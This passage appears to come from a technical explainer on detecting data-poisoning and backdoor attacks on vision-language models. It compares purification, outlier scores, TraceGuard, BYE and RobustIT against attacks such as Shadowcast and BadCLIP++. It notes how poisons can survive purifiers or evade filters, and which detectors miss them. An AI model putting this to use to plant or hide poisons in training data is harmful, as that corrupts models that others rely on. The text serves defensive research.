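An attacker who knows the purifier can try to make the pattern survive it. If the pattern survives, purification moves the embedding only slightly, so the embedding stays near Trump and the poison passes the test. Purifying the training data would fail against the same image for the same reason. A developer could choose among several purifiers at random, which would force the attacker to make one small set of pixel changes work against all of them.

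Another version of the test replaces the purifier with a second encoder. Without using the caption, the developer can compare which photographs in a labelled reference collection each encoder places near the poison. The victim's encoder might place it among pictures of Trump, while the second places it among pictures of Biden. The developer compares neighbours because two encoders generally use unrelated coordinates, so subtracting one embedding from the other would be meaningless.

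Shadowcast and DPOison-VL both transfer to other models to some extent, so they may partly fool a second encoder in the same direction. The two encoders would then disagree less than if only one were vulnerable. Clean images can also cause disagreement, for example when one encoder is better at recognising faces.

*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) measured the similarity between embeddings of clean, attacked and purified images, which is the comparison the purification test requires. It studied attacks on finished models, not on training data. Its tests of purified images allowed pixel changes of up to 16, 32 or 64 steps out of 255, two to eight times what Shadowcast allows. After light purification, the remaining differences resembled random noise, especially with the two larger limits.

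Miao and colleagues plotted the embeddings of clean and protected photographs meant for training and found two separate groups. JPEG compression and blurring brought the groups closer together, and 100 steps of diffusion made them overlap more. This suggests that purification can noticeably move altered training images even with a limit of 8 steps.

The plots are weaker evidence than a detection test. They use t-SNE, which flattens many dimensions into two and doesn't preserve distances faithfully. Miao and colleagues also didn't set a cut-off or count false positives. None of the studies discussed here scores individual training examples by how far their embeddings move, so none provides a recall or false-positive rate for that method.

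### Three ways to score an outlier

Developers can also look for images whose embeddings have unusually few close neighbours. The simplest score is k-distance, the distance from an embedding to its k-th nearest neighbour (the tenth nearest when k = 10). A large k-distance means the image is isolated.

This can be unfair to a clean image that belongs to a thinly populated part of the dataset. Photographs of deep-sea fish may all be far from their neighbours simply because the dataset contains few of them. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) corrects for this by comparing an image's k-distance with those of its neighbours. For an image q with nearest neighbours o₁ to oₖ,

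SLOF(q) = (1/k) × [k-dist(q)/k-dist(o₁) + … + k-dist(q)/k-dist(oₖ)]

A score near 1 means the image is about as isolated as its neighbours, and a higher score means it is more isolated. For example, if k = 3 and an image with a k-distance of 0.6 has neighbours with k-distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, the ratios are 2, 1.5 and 1, and the SLOF score is their mean, 1.5.

*Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* (2024) introduced a further correction, DAO, because the same ratio of distances can mean different things depending on how many directions the data can vary in. Doubling the distance takes in twice as many points if they lie evenly along a line, but 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many if they evenly fill a ten-dimensional space.

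DAO therefore estimates the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) around each neighbour. If F(r) is the share of the data within distance r of a point, LID is the value that r × F′(r)/F(r) approaches as r shrinks to zero, where F′ is the rate at which F grows. When the share grows in proportion to rᵐ, this value is m. DAO raises each ratio in the SLOF formula to the power of the neighbour's LID:

DAO(q) = (1/k) × Σ [k-dist(q)/k-dist(o)]^LID(o)

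where the sum runs over the k neighbours. In the example above, if every neighbour had an LID of 2, the ratios would become 4, 2.25 and 1, and the DAO score would be about 2.4. SLOF is the special case in which every LID is 1.

### Why outlier tests work on some backdoors

In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) applied these scores to backdoors in CLIP. They trained a CLIP model on the suspect dataset and used it to compute the embeddings. During training, the embeddings of images that contain the same trigger move into a small region far from those of other images.

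The program compares images in random batches of 1,024. If one image in 10,000 is a poison, there is about a 90% chance that a poison in a batch is the only one there, so its nearest neighbours are clean images that are far away. As the poison rate rises, more poisons appear in the same batch. If they are close neighbours, their k-distances fall, which could keep the program from detecting them.

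Huang and colleagues measured detection by the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, where 50% is no better than guessing. SLOF reached 99.9% for a backdoor triggered by a small square patch, using ResNet-50, a common type of encoder. When they removed the 10% of data with the highest DAO scores and trained a new model on the rest, most of the attacks they tried succeeded less than 1% of the time.

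Results were mixed for clean-label backdoors, in which Huang and colleagues added the patch only to images whose captions already named the attacker's target. SLOF reached 97.1% with ResNet-50 but 71.5% with a second type of encoder, on which the attack succeeded only 19% of the time.

Shadowcast images have no shared patch, and a developer may examine them with an encoder that has never trained on the poisons. An altered Biden photograph would get an embedding like that of an ordinary Trump photograph if the alteration fully fools that encoder, or like that of an ordinary Biden photograph if it has no effect. In either case, the embedding might not stand out as an outlier. If the alteration only partly works, the embedding might fall between the two groups, where an outlier test would have a better chance of finding it.

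### Outlier tests on DPOison-VL

Jian and Yang computed all three scores for their car and traffic-light poisons, using two versions of CLIP that they had not trained on the suspect data. The table shows the average poison recall across the two tasks when each filter removed a fixed share of the images.

| Encoder | Score | Recall when removing 5% | Recall when removing 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random removal | 5.00% | 10.00% |
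| CLIP ViT-B/32 | k-distance | 0.00% | 0.33% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | SLOF | 3.50% | 8.46% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | DAO | 0.16% | 0.81% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | k-distance | 0.00% | 0.33% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | SLOF | 4.88% | 12.93% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DAO | 0.33% | 0.98% |

Only one result beats random removal, and only by about three percentage points. k-distance found none of the poisons when it removed 5% of the images. The percentages are consistent with about 615 poisons per task, so chance can't plausibly explain finding none.

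A likely explanation, though still an inference, is that the poison images resemble one another too much. One set shows blue cars and the other green traffic lights, while the clean images cover a wide range of subjects. A blue car image has many close neighbours among the other poisons, so its k-distance is small and the filter removes isolated clean images first.

The SLOF results fit this explanation. SLOF divides an image's k-distance by the k-distances of its neighbours, and in a crowded group both are small. The poisons therefore score near 1, like ordinary images, and the filter removes them at close to the random rate. DAO's lower recall is harder to explain without the LID estimates, which determine how strongly DAO magnifies each difference.

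Repeated photographs may contribute too. Jian and Yang made each set from fewer than 250 photographs and allowed more than one poison per photograph. With about 615 poisons, each photograph would appear about 2.5 times on average, with slightly different changes each time. But their clean data also repeated images, with 12,283 pairs from 5,392 images, or about 2.3 pairs per image, so repetition alone is a weak explanation.

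Running the filters on unaltered photographs of the same cars and traffic lights would help show whether the filters detect the attack. If those photographs scored equally low, the filters would be responding to the subject instead.

### Outlier tests on Shadowcast and MP-Nav

In their comparison of defences, Li and colleagues tested Huang and colleagues' filter under the name Detect-CLIP. It found 50% of the Shadowcast poisons while removing 4.97% of the clean examples. Its recall was about ten times that of random removal, and it did far better than CLIPScore or VDC on the same attack.

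Even so, the attack succeeded 97.7% of the time after training on the filtered data, compared with 97.2% without a filter. About 50 poisons would have remained, which is enough for the attack to succeed most of the time on Ge and colleagues' curve.

On MP-Nav, Detect-CLIP found 10% of the poisons, probably two images, and removed 2.68% of the clean examples. Random removal at the same rate would find at least two poisons about 10% of the time. After filtering, the attack still succeeded 92.8% of the time, down from 94.3%.

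In another experiment, Li and colleagues used a CLIP model that had not trained on the suspect data to measure how closely other embeddings surrounded each image's embedding. This time they treated images with crowded embeddings as suspicious. With a cut-off that would flag 5% of clean images, the test caught 75% of the MP-Nav poisons but only 3% of the Shadowcast ones.

The MP-Nav result supports the idea that poisons can be too close together for an outlier test to find. Li and colleagues say that MP-Nav selects images in a way that concentrates them in one visual neighbourhood, so a developer who looked only for isolated images would be looking for the opposite pattern. But routinely removing tightly clustered images would also discard images of common subjects.

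The Shadowcast results are harder to explain. In the CLIP model's embeddings, its poisoned images had neighbors about as close as those of clean images, so searching for unusually isolated or crowded images should not have found them. Detect-CLIP still caught half. Huang and colleagues' method trains its encoder on the suspect data, which may have separated the poisons from the clean images where a ready-made encoder did not.

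It is also unclear how well the rerun represents the method. On a patch backdoor, Detect-CLIP found 4.8% of the poisons and removed 4.95% of the clean data, no better than random removal. Huang and colleagues had detected that kind of attack almost perfectly. The two studies used different amounts of data, and neither explains the discrepancy. The 50% recall on Shadowcast is therefore promising but needs a second test.

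### Unusual images and altered images without an attacker

An image can stand out for innocent reasons. When Huang and colleagues inspected the highest-scoring images in Conceptual Captions, they found placeholders for pictures that were no longer available. They also found 798 similar pictures with the same caption about a birthday cake with number-shaped candles.

Huang and colleagues suspected that the cake pictures had accidentally created a backdoor. They recovered one trigger pattern from their own CLIP model and another from a publicly released one. Adding these patterns to test images produced the cake-related answer 92% and 99% of the time. Removing the cake pictures might make a model safer even though nobody meant to attack it.

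Someone may also alter an image to protect the person in it, rather than to plant a false answer. Miao and colleagues' protection has the same pixel limit as Shadowcast and DPOison-VL. It tries to turn each photograph's embedding in the opposite direction from the original, which makes it harder for the model to connect the person's ordinary appearance with the text.

People who use this protection have good reason to alter every photograph they post. The model could still identify a person in 50.7% of new photographs when 80% of that person's training photographs were protected, but in only 2.1% when all of them were. A web crawl could therefore collect many altered photographs of one person, all with accurate captions, and a test that detects faint perturbations could flag the whole group.

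Where the embeddings have moved might help a developer tell an attack from protection. If the embeddings of a group of Biden photographs all resemble those of Trump pictures, that suggests an attempt to confuse the two men. Embeddings that have moved away from Biden without approaching any other person fit protection better. This evidence would be less useful against DPOison-VL, whose images don't have to resemble the concept it attacks.

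A developer can act on a flagged photograph without knowing the contributor's motive. Leaving it out of the training set removes a possible poison and respects the owner's wishes if the owner didn't want a model to learn from it. Purifying the photograph and keeping it could undo any protection the owner added.

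## What comparing examples across the dataset can reveal

A Shadowcast poison can pass any test that examines it on its own, because its caption is true and matches the picture. But the image and the caption can have different neighbours in the dataset, which a program can discover only by comparing the poison with other examples. If an encoder represents an altered photograph of Biden as Trump, the most similar images will be photographs of Trump, while the most similar captions will be about Biden.

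Li and colleagues' filter, TraceGuard, checks for these mismatches. It uses public pretrained encoders and doesn't need the victim model, so a developer can run it before training.

### Why poisons have to push the same way

Fifty poisons are mixed with thousands of clean examples, so they can change the model's answer only if their effects on training add up. Li and colleagues use this observation in an argument about what every successful attack needs.

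Let J measure how strongly the trained model shows the attacker's behaviour, for instance the average log-probability it gives to "Joe Biden" when it sees Trump. The attack succeeds if the poisons raise J by at least some amount κ. When each poison has only a small effect, the total increase is roughly the sum of the separate effects. Group the poisons by the pattern they share, such as a trigger or the link between Trump's appearance and Biden's name. Then

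increase in J = R + ε × [I(z₁) + I(z₂) + …]

where ε is the poisoned share of the dataset and R is whatever the approximation leaves out. I(z) depends on how many of the poisons carry pattern z and how much each of them contributes on average. If R alone is too small to make the attack succeed, at least one pattern must satisfy

I(z) ≥ (κ − |R|) / (ε × number of patterns)

If κ = 1 and |R| = 0.2 (invented values), and a single pattern appears in 1% of the data, I(z) must be at least 80. Halving the number of poisons doubles this minimum to 160, so each poison must have a stronger effect when there are fewer of them.

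The effect of a group also depends on whether its gradients point the same way. Fifty gradients of length 1 have an average of length 1 if they all agree, but of only 0.14 if they are at right angles to one another. In a linear layer, the inner product of two examples' gradients is

gᵢ · gⱼ = (hᵢ · hⱼ) × (δᵢ · δⱼ)

where h is the signal entering the layer and δ is the error at its output. The Trump-to-Biden poisons all make the same name more probable, which tends to align their errors. Their images all have embeddings like those of Trump photographs, which tends to align their signals. Their gradients should therefore reinforce one another.

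This argument shows that the poisons must work together, but a filter may still be unable to detect that they do. The gradients belong to a model that the developer hasn't trained yet, and TraceGuard looks for signs of them in the embeddings of other encoders. The minimum also falls as the number of patterns grows. With 20 patterns instead of one, the strongest would need to reach only 4 in the example above.

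Clean data can also push a model in one direction. Five hundred dog photographs with captions about dogs do this, as they should. Li and colleagues therefore treat the usefulness of their features as a prediction to test, because the derivation does not guarantee it.

### Measuring whether neighbours agree

For every example, TraceGuard finds the ten nearest images and, separately, the ten nearest captions. It then checks whether examples that are close in one respect are also close in the other. With cosine similarity as the measure of closeness, neighbour support has two directions:

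image-to-text support = average similarity between the example's caption and the captions of its image neighbours

text-to-image support = average similarity between the example's image and the images of its text neighbours

An example with low support is suspicious. *LEMoN* (Zhang, Balagopalan et al., 2024) had already used this two-way comparison to find honest captioning mistakes, such as a photograph of a train with the caption "This is a plane from the front view". The images most similar to the photograph have captions about trains, which exposes the error.

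The next table gives invented similarities for a poisoned Biden photograph, using two neighbours of each kind instead of ten.

| Neighbour | Similarity to the poison's image | Similarity to the poison's caption |
|---|---|---|
| Trump photograph 1 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Trump photograph 2 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Biden photograph 1 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Biden photograph 2 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

The Trump photographs are the image neighbours, and their captions give an image-to-text support of 0.50. The Biden photographs are the text neighbours, and their images give a text-to-image support of 0.60.

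The support gap compares these values with how close the neighbours are in the respect that made them neighbours:

support gap = the larger of (average image similarity to image neighbours − image-to-text support) and (average caption similarity to text neighbours − text-to-image support)

In the example, the two differences are 0.85 − 0.50 = 0.35 and 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, so the gap is 0.35. The gap would be close to zero for a clean photograph whose neighbours are about equally similar in both respects.

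Neighbour disagreement looks one step further. Imagine hopping from an example to one of its image neighbours, and from there to one of that example's text neighbours. Then start again and take the two hops in the opposite order. Let A be the matrix whose row i holds the probabilities of reaching each example by an image hop from i, and B the same matrix for text hops. Then

neighbour disagreement = ‖row i of AB − row i of BA‖

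Suppose an image hop from the poison leads to Trump example T1 or T2 with equal probability, and a text hop from either leads to one of the other two examples among T1, T2 and T3. The two hops then end at T1, T2 and T3 with probabilities of ¼, ¼ and ½. If the text hop comes first, they end at three Biden examples with the same probabilities. The two sets of destinations don't overlap, and the distance between the two probability distributions is √0.75, or about 0.87. A clean photograph of Biden scores 0 if it reaches the same Biden examples with the same probabilities in either order.

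These examples assume that the dataset contains photographs of Trump and that the alteration works on TraceGuard's encoder as well as the victim's, but neither is certain. If the alteration has no effect on TraceGuard's encoder, the poison's nearest images may be ordinary photographs of Biden, and both sets of neighbours may agree.

### Two ways of using the text

Text-span frequency is the phrase-frequency score that caught almost none of the Shadowcast and MP-Nav poisons in the earlier caption tests. The score depends only on the caption's most common span (a short piece of text, such as a phrase), which helps explain the poor result. Suppose "Joe Biden" appears in 85 of 3,550 captions, or 2.4%, and "the image shows" appears in 1,000, or 28%. A poison caption containing both phrases scores 28% whether or not it includes the name, the same as any clean caption with that opening.

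Text-span erasure gain tests the effect of each phrase on the match between the caption and its image neighbours. TraceGuard deletes one span at a time from the example's caption, leaves the neighbours and their captions unchanged, and recomputes the image-to-text support:

erasure gain = the largest increase in image-to-text support from deleting one span, or 0 if no deletion increases it

A Shadowcast caption without "Joe Biden" might describe a man in a suit at a podium, which would also fit many photographs of Trump. If deleting the name raises the support from 0.50 to 0.70, the erasure gain is 0.20.

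The limit on text-only tests does not apply to this score, because TraceGuard uses the image to select captions for the comparison. Changing the pixels can change the neighbours, and so the score, even when every caption stays the same.

### How well each feature works alone

Li and colleagues tested each feature with a cut-off that flags 5% of clean examples. The table shows the share of poisons above that cut-off for Shadowcast and for MP-Nav, a variant of Shadowcast with more carefully chosen concepts and images.

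| Feature | Shadowcast poisons caught | MP-Nav poisons caught |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour disagreement | 90% | 75% |
| Text-span erasure gain | 72% | 55% |
| Support gap | 70% | 0% |
| Image-to-text support | 17% | 35% |
| Text-to-image support | 6% | 80% |
| Text-span frequency | 2% | 0% |

Neighbour disagreement would leave about 10 of 100 Shadowcast poisons in the dataset. On Ge and colleagues' curve, an attack with 10 poisons succeeds about 22% of the time. Erasure gain and text-span frequency both examine phrases in the captions, but erasure gain caught 72% of poisons and text-span frequency caught 2%. Captions became useful for detection when TraceGuard compared them with the captions of similar images.

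In the Trump and Biden example, both directions gave low support, but on Shadowcast the typical poison had slightly more neighbour support than the typical clean example, possibly because the poisons were one another's neighbours. In a dataset of random web photographs, an image encoded as Trump may have few real pictures of Trump near it but dozens of other poisons, whose captions also name Biden.

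In the LEMoN paper, Zhang and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that comparing neighbours finds wrong captions better than chance as long as some neighbours have correct ones. In their formula, the average difference between wrong and correct captions is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the share of neighbours with wrong captions. If eight of an example's ten neighbours are also mislabelled, the difference is only a fifth of what it would be if all ten were labelled correctly. Shadowcast captions are correct to a person, but they act like wrong captions for an encoder that represents the picture as one of Trump.

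Neighbour disagreement may remain more effective when many poisons are clustered together. If the two orders of hopping lead to different examples, with each order spread evenly over 100 destinations, the disagreement is √(2/100), or 0.14. If each order reaches only 20 destinations, the disagreement rises to √(2/20), or 0.32. A tight group of poisons can therefore score high because the hops end on few examples. Large groups of similar clean photographs could score high for the same reason.

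Li and colleagues also made weaker versions of the attacks with the same number of poisons. For Shadowcast, they reduced the alignment between the original and destination concepts, which lowered the success rate from 97.2% to 55% and then to 10%. As the attack weakened, the poisons looked more like clean data on these features. This is evidence that the features respond to more than the number of poisons or their subject. But they weakened the attack by reducing the association that several of the features measure, so the test doesn't show that every way of hiding a poison would also weaken it. It would also be useful to run the filter on unaltered Biden photographs with the same captions.

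### Turning six scores into a list of removals

No single feature worked for every attack. Neighbour disagreement caught only 16% of the poisons from BadCLIP, a backdoor on CLIP models, and the best feature on that attack caught 28%. TraceGuard therefore converts each score into a percentile, with the most suspicious examples at the top, and builds five rankings from the six features:

| Ranking | Percentiles it uses |
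|---|---|
| Neighbour support | The geometric mean of the two directions |
| Text patterns | The larger of erasure gain and text-span frequency |
| Text and neighbours | The larger of erasure gain and support gap |
| Disagreement | Neighbour disagreement |
| Any feature | The largest of all six |

A simple average would hide a poison that stands out on one feature and looks ordinary on the other five. When Li and colleagues tried averaging and removed the same number of examples, MP-Nav still succeeded 80.5% of the time.

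TraceGuard counts how many of the five rankings place an example in their top 10%. The count can overstate agreement between the rankings, because one very high erasure gain can lift an example in three of them at once. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings are not independent and that the count is not a probability of poisoning.

The filter then chooses a base ranking whose top examples also do well in the others, and decides how far down the list to cut. It tries set shares of the dataset, from 1% to 70%. For each share p, it calculates the contrast c, which is the average count above the cut minus the average count below it. Among shares with a contrast of at least 1, it picks the one with the largest value of

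p × (c − 2)

If the contrast is 3.6 for the top 1% of examples, 3.0 for the top 5% and 2.3 for the top 10%, the formula gives 0.016, 0.05 and 0.03, so TraceGuard selects the top 5%. A larger set scores higher only if its examples still stand out from the rest.

This selection is provisional. TraceGuard next looks for phrases that recur among the selected examples but are rare in the dataset, and forms an alternative set from every example that contains them. This can add poisons below the cut and drop unrelated examples above it. If a feature's values fall sharply after a small group at the top, that group can form another alternative. TraceGuard then removes the examples in the qualifying alternative with the greatest contrast, or those in the original selection if no alternative qualifies.

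On MP-Nav, the provisional set contained 5% of the poisons and 20.1% of the clean examples. After this last stage, the final set contained all of the poisons and 4.4% of the clean examples.

### Results on poisons with true captions

Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard with the same settings on 19 poisoned datasets. On average, it removed 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples. Of the three other filters, VDC removed the largest share of poisons, averaging 46.9%, but it also removed an average of 23.0% of the clean examples. Against models trained on the data that TraceGuard kept, 13 of the 19 attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time, by each attack's own measure of success.

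Three of the datasets contained clean-label poisons for vision-language models:

| Attack | Poison recall | False-positive rate | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowcast | 100% | 7.39% | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| MP-Nav | 100% | 4.45% | 94.3% | 0.7% |
| CBV | 90% | 5.79% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

TraceGuard did far better against Shadowcast and MP-Nav than any other filter in the comparison, although these results come from its own designers. The CBV result is little evidence about protection because the attack barely worked even without a filter.

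In an experiment on MP-Nav, removing the text features made the filter nearly useless, but so did removing either of two other groups of features. The attack's success rate after filtering was 0.7% with the full method, 90.3% without the text features, 95.0% without neighbour support, and 93.3% without both neighbour disagreement and the support gap. With no filtering, it was 94.3%.

Even that comparison may exaggerate the importance of each group. Li and colleagues say that in their feature tests they rebuilt only the provisional set after leaving features out. With all six features, the provisional set caught 5% of the MP-Nav poisons. If the trained models in this experiment used those provisional sets, most of the jump to 90.3% came from skipping the last stage. The single-feature results are better evidence that text helps when a filter combines it with the images, since erasure gain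 alone caught more than half of the poisons in both attacks.

### What the filter removes along with the poisons

At the Shadowcast false-positive rate, a developer with 3,500 clean examples and 50 poisons would lose about 259 clean examples, or about five for every poison. Li and colleagues apparently used about 100 poisons. Their percentages match removing exactly 10% of a dataset with 3,439 clean examples and 100 poisons. The MP-Nav figures match removing exactly 5% of a dataset with 20 poisons. The number of clean examples lost may therefore depend largely on the round percentage of the dataset that TraceGuard selects for removal.

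The model's score on Li and colleagues' clean test also fell by 18.8 points on Shadowcast and 14.2 on MP-Nav. The natural explanation would be the loss of clean data, but a separate set of Shadowcast training runs points elsewhere:

| Examples removed before training | Attack success | Score on the clean test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 90.2% |
| As many as TraceGuard removes, chosen at random from the clean data | 98.2% | 93.0% |
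| TraceGuard's selection | 0.2% | 72.0% |
| All poisons and no clean examples | 0.2% | 69.5% |

A model trained on all the clean data and no poisons scored 69.5%, slightly below the model trained on TraceGuard's selection, so removing the poisons explains the drop. The poisons had raised the score to 90.2%, perhaps because the test includes the destination concepts, which the poison captions describe correctly. Similarly, Jian and Yang's poisoned models became better at recognising blue cars and green lights. Shadowcast made little difference to scores on the broader benchmarks that Xu and colleagues used.

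TraceGuard also removes examples from data that contains no poisons. It deleted 5% of clean data from Conceptual Captions, and 5% and 10% from two parts of COCO, a collection of photographs with captions written by people. When Li and colleagues mixed equal amounts of data from four sources, it deleted 20% of the mixture, including 41% of the examples from Conceptual Captions and 6% of those from COCO's validation set. A developer who combined web captions with carefully written ones could lose much of the web data even without an attack.

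TraceGuard will almost inevitably remove some examples, so a removal is not evidence that someone poisoned the dataset. If no share of the dataset reaches the required contrast, TraceGuard provisionally selects the smallest share, 1%, and removes it unless another set qualifies.

The computation required is moderate. On a machine with six high-end graphics processors, encoding and scoring datasets of about 100,000 examples took 13 to 32 minutes, and selection took another 16 to 22 minutes. The set that Xu and colleagues poisoned is much smaller, at about 3,500 pairs.

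### Small shares of poison and mixed attacks

*BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result can depend on the dataset. The attack used a small pattern like a QR code as the trigger and inserted words about the attacker's target into otherwise unchanged captions. The backdoor worked 99.99% of the time when only 0.3% of the data was poisoned. Huang and colleagues point out that simpler backdoors on CLIP can work with 0.01%, so a filter has to work even when very little of the data is poisoned.

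In the main comparison, TraceGuard caught every BadCLIP++ poison, and the reported figures imply a poison share of about 0.3%. Li and colleagues then drew new datasets with different shares of poison. At all four shares they tried between 0% and 5%, TraceGuard removed 10% of the data but missed every poison. It caught them all at 20%. Differences in the surrounding examples probably explain why TraceGuard caught every poison in the main comparison but none in the new low-share datasets.

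More poison did not always make detection easier either. For another backdoor, which uses an ordinary visual concept as its trigger, TraceGuard's recall fell from 100% when poisons made up 10% of the data to 3.4% when they made up 20%. The experiments that varied the share of poison did not include Shadowcast, so TraceGuard's perfect recall on Shadowcast comes from one dataset with about 100 poisons. Shadowcast can succeed most of the time with 30, and we don't yet know how many of those TraceGuard would catch.

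One attack can also cause TraceGuard to miss another in the same dataset, because the filter selects only one set of examples to remove. Li and colleagues put 600 poisons among 100,000 examples and varied the mix of attacks. When they combined BadCLIP++ with a simple patch backdoor, the filter caught all of the BadCLIP++ poisons but only 4.7% of the patch poisons. When they added two more attacks in equal numbers, it caught at least 90% of the patch poisons and of each new kind, but less than 1% of the BadCLIP++ poisons.

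### The choice of encoder

TraceGuard's results above all use one version of CLIP, ViT-B/32. Li and colleagues repeated the filtering with four other pretrained encoders and the same rules. Each cell gives the share of poisons removed, followed by the share of clean examples removed:

| Encoder | Shadowcast | MP-Nav |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (default) | 100% / 7.4% | 100% / 4.5% |
| CLIP RN50 | 2% / 5.1% | 0% / 5.0% |
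| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 3% / 11.3% | 0% / 11.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 100% / 49.9% | 100% / 53.3% |
| SigLIP Base | 100% / 7.4% | 0% / 9.7% |

Two of the alternatives did worse than random removal on both attacks. OpenCLIP found every poison but discarded about half of the clean data. SigLIP matched the default on Shadowcast but found no poisons on MP-Nav.

The pattern extends beyond these two attacks. Average recall across all 19 datasets is 98.4% with the default encoder and between 28% and 72% with the other four. Some dependence on the encoder is unavoidable, because an alteration may fool one encoder and not another. But the default's large lead may also mean that TraceGuard's fixed thresholds suit that encoder and these datasets particularly well.

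A developer facing an unknown attack has no labelled poisons to help choose an encoder. The developer could make a few Shadowcast poisons, add them to the data and see which encoder makes them detectable. The result would apply only to attacks that resemble Shadowcast.

DPOison-VL might evade all of these encoders, because it isn't designed to give an image another concept's embedding. An altered picture of a blue car could still have blue cars as both its image neighbours and its text neighbours. The influence argument would still hold, since the poisons must push the model in the same direction, but the features might not reveal this shared influence. The 19 attacks did not include DPOison-VL. Attackers who know how a filter works can also adapt their poisons to it, sometimes without weakening the attack.

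### When a few missed poisons are enough

Finding nearly all the poisons may not stop an attack. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attaches captions about one class of object to images of another, choosing and rewriting the text so that its background details suit the target class. TraceGuard removed 91% of these poisons, but the attack remained as successful as before.

Li and colleagues ran further tests to find out why. Without filtering, the attack succeeded 81.2% of the time in these runs. When they removed only the poisons that TraceGuard had detected and kept all the clean data, the remaining 9% of the poisons was still enough for the attack to succeed 79.0% of the time. When they removed those as well, the rate fell to 1.6%.

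## What training on the data can reveal

A filter that runs before training can't measure how much the poisons it misses will affect the model, but researchers can measure this once the model is trained. Training also gives them evidence that the raw data lacks, such as which parts of an image affect an answer and which examples led the model to give that answer.

### Attention drawn to a patch

The language model in LLaVA-1.5 receives a picture as 576 image tokens, each covering a small square. When it produces a word, it gives every token a weight, called attention, that controls how much the token contributes. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* that a trigger in a backdoored model draws attention away from the rest of the picture. They built a filter called BYE (Believe Your Eyes) that uses this effect.

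The developer first fine-tunes the model on the whole suspect dataset, then runs it on each training example. At every layer, BYE records the attention a₁ to a₅₇₆ that the image tokens receive as the answer begins, and computes its entropy:

H = −(a₁ log a₁ + a₂ log a₂ + … + a₅₇₆ log a₅₇₆)

Attention spread evenly over all the tokens has an entropy of about 6.4. If one token receives 90% of the attention and the others share the rest evenly, the entropy is about 1.0.

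BYE fits two bell curves to the entropies at each layer, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. It keeps the layers where the curves are far apart:

|μ₁ − μ₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) ≥ 2

It then averages each example's entropy over those layers, fits two bell curves to the averages, and deletes the group with the lower entropy. The developer then retrains on the remaining examples.

In the main tests, Rong and colleagues put a small black square in the centre of 10% of the images and paired them all with the same false answer, such as "Backdoor Attack!". On a set of science questions, BYE caught 94.7% of the poisons and, judging by the reported figures, deleted only about 7 of some 5,600 clean examples. The attack's success rate fell from 97.3% to 0.05%. The filter also worked when they moved the square around, replaced it with a checkerboard or used several patches.

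All of these poisons had a visible trigger and a false answer. A text filter that looked for repeated answers would have caught them too. Rong and colleagues didn't test a clean-label poison, and the comparison of defences in the TraceGuard study didn't include BYE.

BYE may not find Shadowcast poisons. Their changes cover the whole image, so no single patch can attract the attention. If the collision works, the encoder's output resembles its output for an ordinary photograph of Trump, and attention should spread over the poisoned image as usual. The entropies might then not form two distinct groups in any layer, and BYE would have no layer to use. Shadowcast can also succeed when poisons make up about 1% of the data, and a group that small is harder to fit with a separate curve than the 10% in these tests.

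Ge and colleagues adapted BYE to test whole models. They averaged the entropy for each model in a collection and classified the lower-entropy group as backdoored. A developer can use this result to decide against using a model, but not to identify the examples to remove.

### Tracing a false answer to its examples

Influence methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular answer. Suppose a developer has noticed that the model calls Trump "Biden". Let A be the average log-probability of that false answer on photographs of Trump, G the gradient of A, and g the gradient of the loss on one training example. A training step of size η on that example changes A by approximately

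change in A ≈ −η × (G · g)

The developer computes this score for every example and inspects the examples with the largest positive values. This requires one gradient per example, about as much computation as another pass over the data. The starting model or copies saved during training work better than the final model, because by the end of training the model already fits the poisons well and their gradients have shrunk.

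Jian and Yang use nearly the same calculation to rank their candidate poisons. A defender could apply that ranking to the training data, where the best poisons should score highest, but would first need to know the false answer. Jian and Yang didn't test this defence.

Li and colleagues made a related measurement in the TraceGuard study, although their purpose was to explain the filter's features. They sampled up to 512 clean and 512 poisoned examples for each of three attacks and estimated how strongly each example reinforced the association that the poisons shared. Defining that association required knowing which examples were poisoned. All three attacks were backdoors with triggers, so the experiment doesn't cover trigger-free pixel poisons either.

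The influence estimates agreed with TraceGuard's features on some attacks but not others. For BadCLIP, the rank correlation between influence and neighbour support was 0.76. For a backdoor triggered by an ordinary word, none of the six features had a correlation with influence above 0.26, yet removing the examples TraceGuard selected cut the attack's success rate from 34.4% to 1.6%. Scores for single examples can therefore fail to reflect their combined effect.

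### Training that resists poisons

A developer can try to stop the model from learning from the poisons instead of trying to find them. *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs* (Xun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes Robust Instruction Tuning (RobustIT), which changes training in two ways.

The first change penalises the model for reacting to small disturbances. At each step, the program flips the image or shifts its colours slightly, and drops words from the instruction or replaces them with synonyms. It then adds a term to the loss:

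total loss = ordinary loss + α × (squared change in the connector's output + squared change in the text's embedding)

A trigger usually has to appear in a fixed form, but a dog is still recognizable when the picture is flipped. The penalty should therefore favour features like the dog's, which survive such changes, over the trigger.

The second change acts on the connector's channels, the separate numbers it passes to the language model. Xun and colleagues observed that triggers make some channels unusually active. Their program keeps a running average of each channel's activity and switches off the most active half.

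RobustIT was tested on Otter, a VLM with a frozen encoder, against seven backdoor attacks at a 1% poison rate. On one image collection, it cut the success rate from 90.6% to 0.8% for an attack that blends a faint trigger into the whole picture. Using both of its changes increased training time by 14%, from 1,206 to 1,373 seconds. Every attack used a trigger, so the tests didn't show whether RobustIT works on Shadowcast, which has no trigger.

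The TraceGuard study tested this. The table combines the changes that Li and colleagues report for RobustIT with the scores of their undefended models. The last column gives the clean-test score of a model trained on the same data with all poisons removed.

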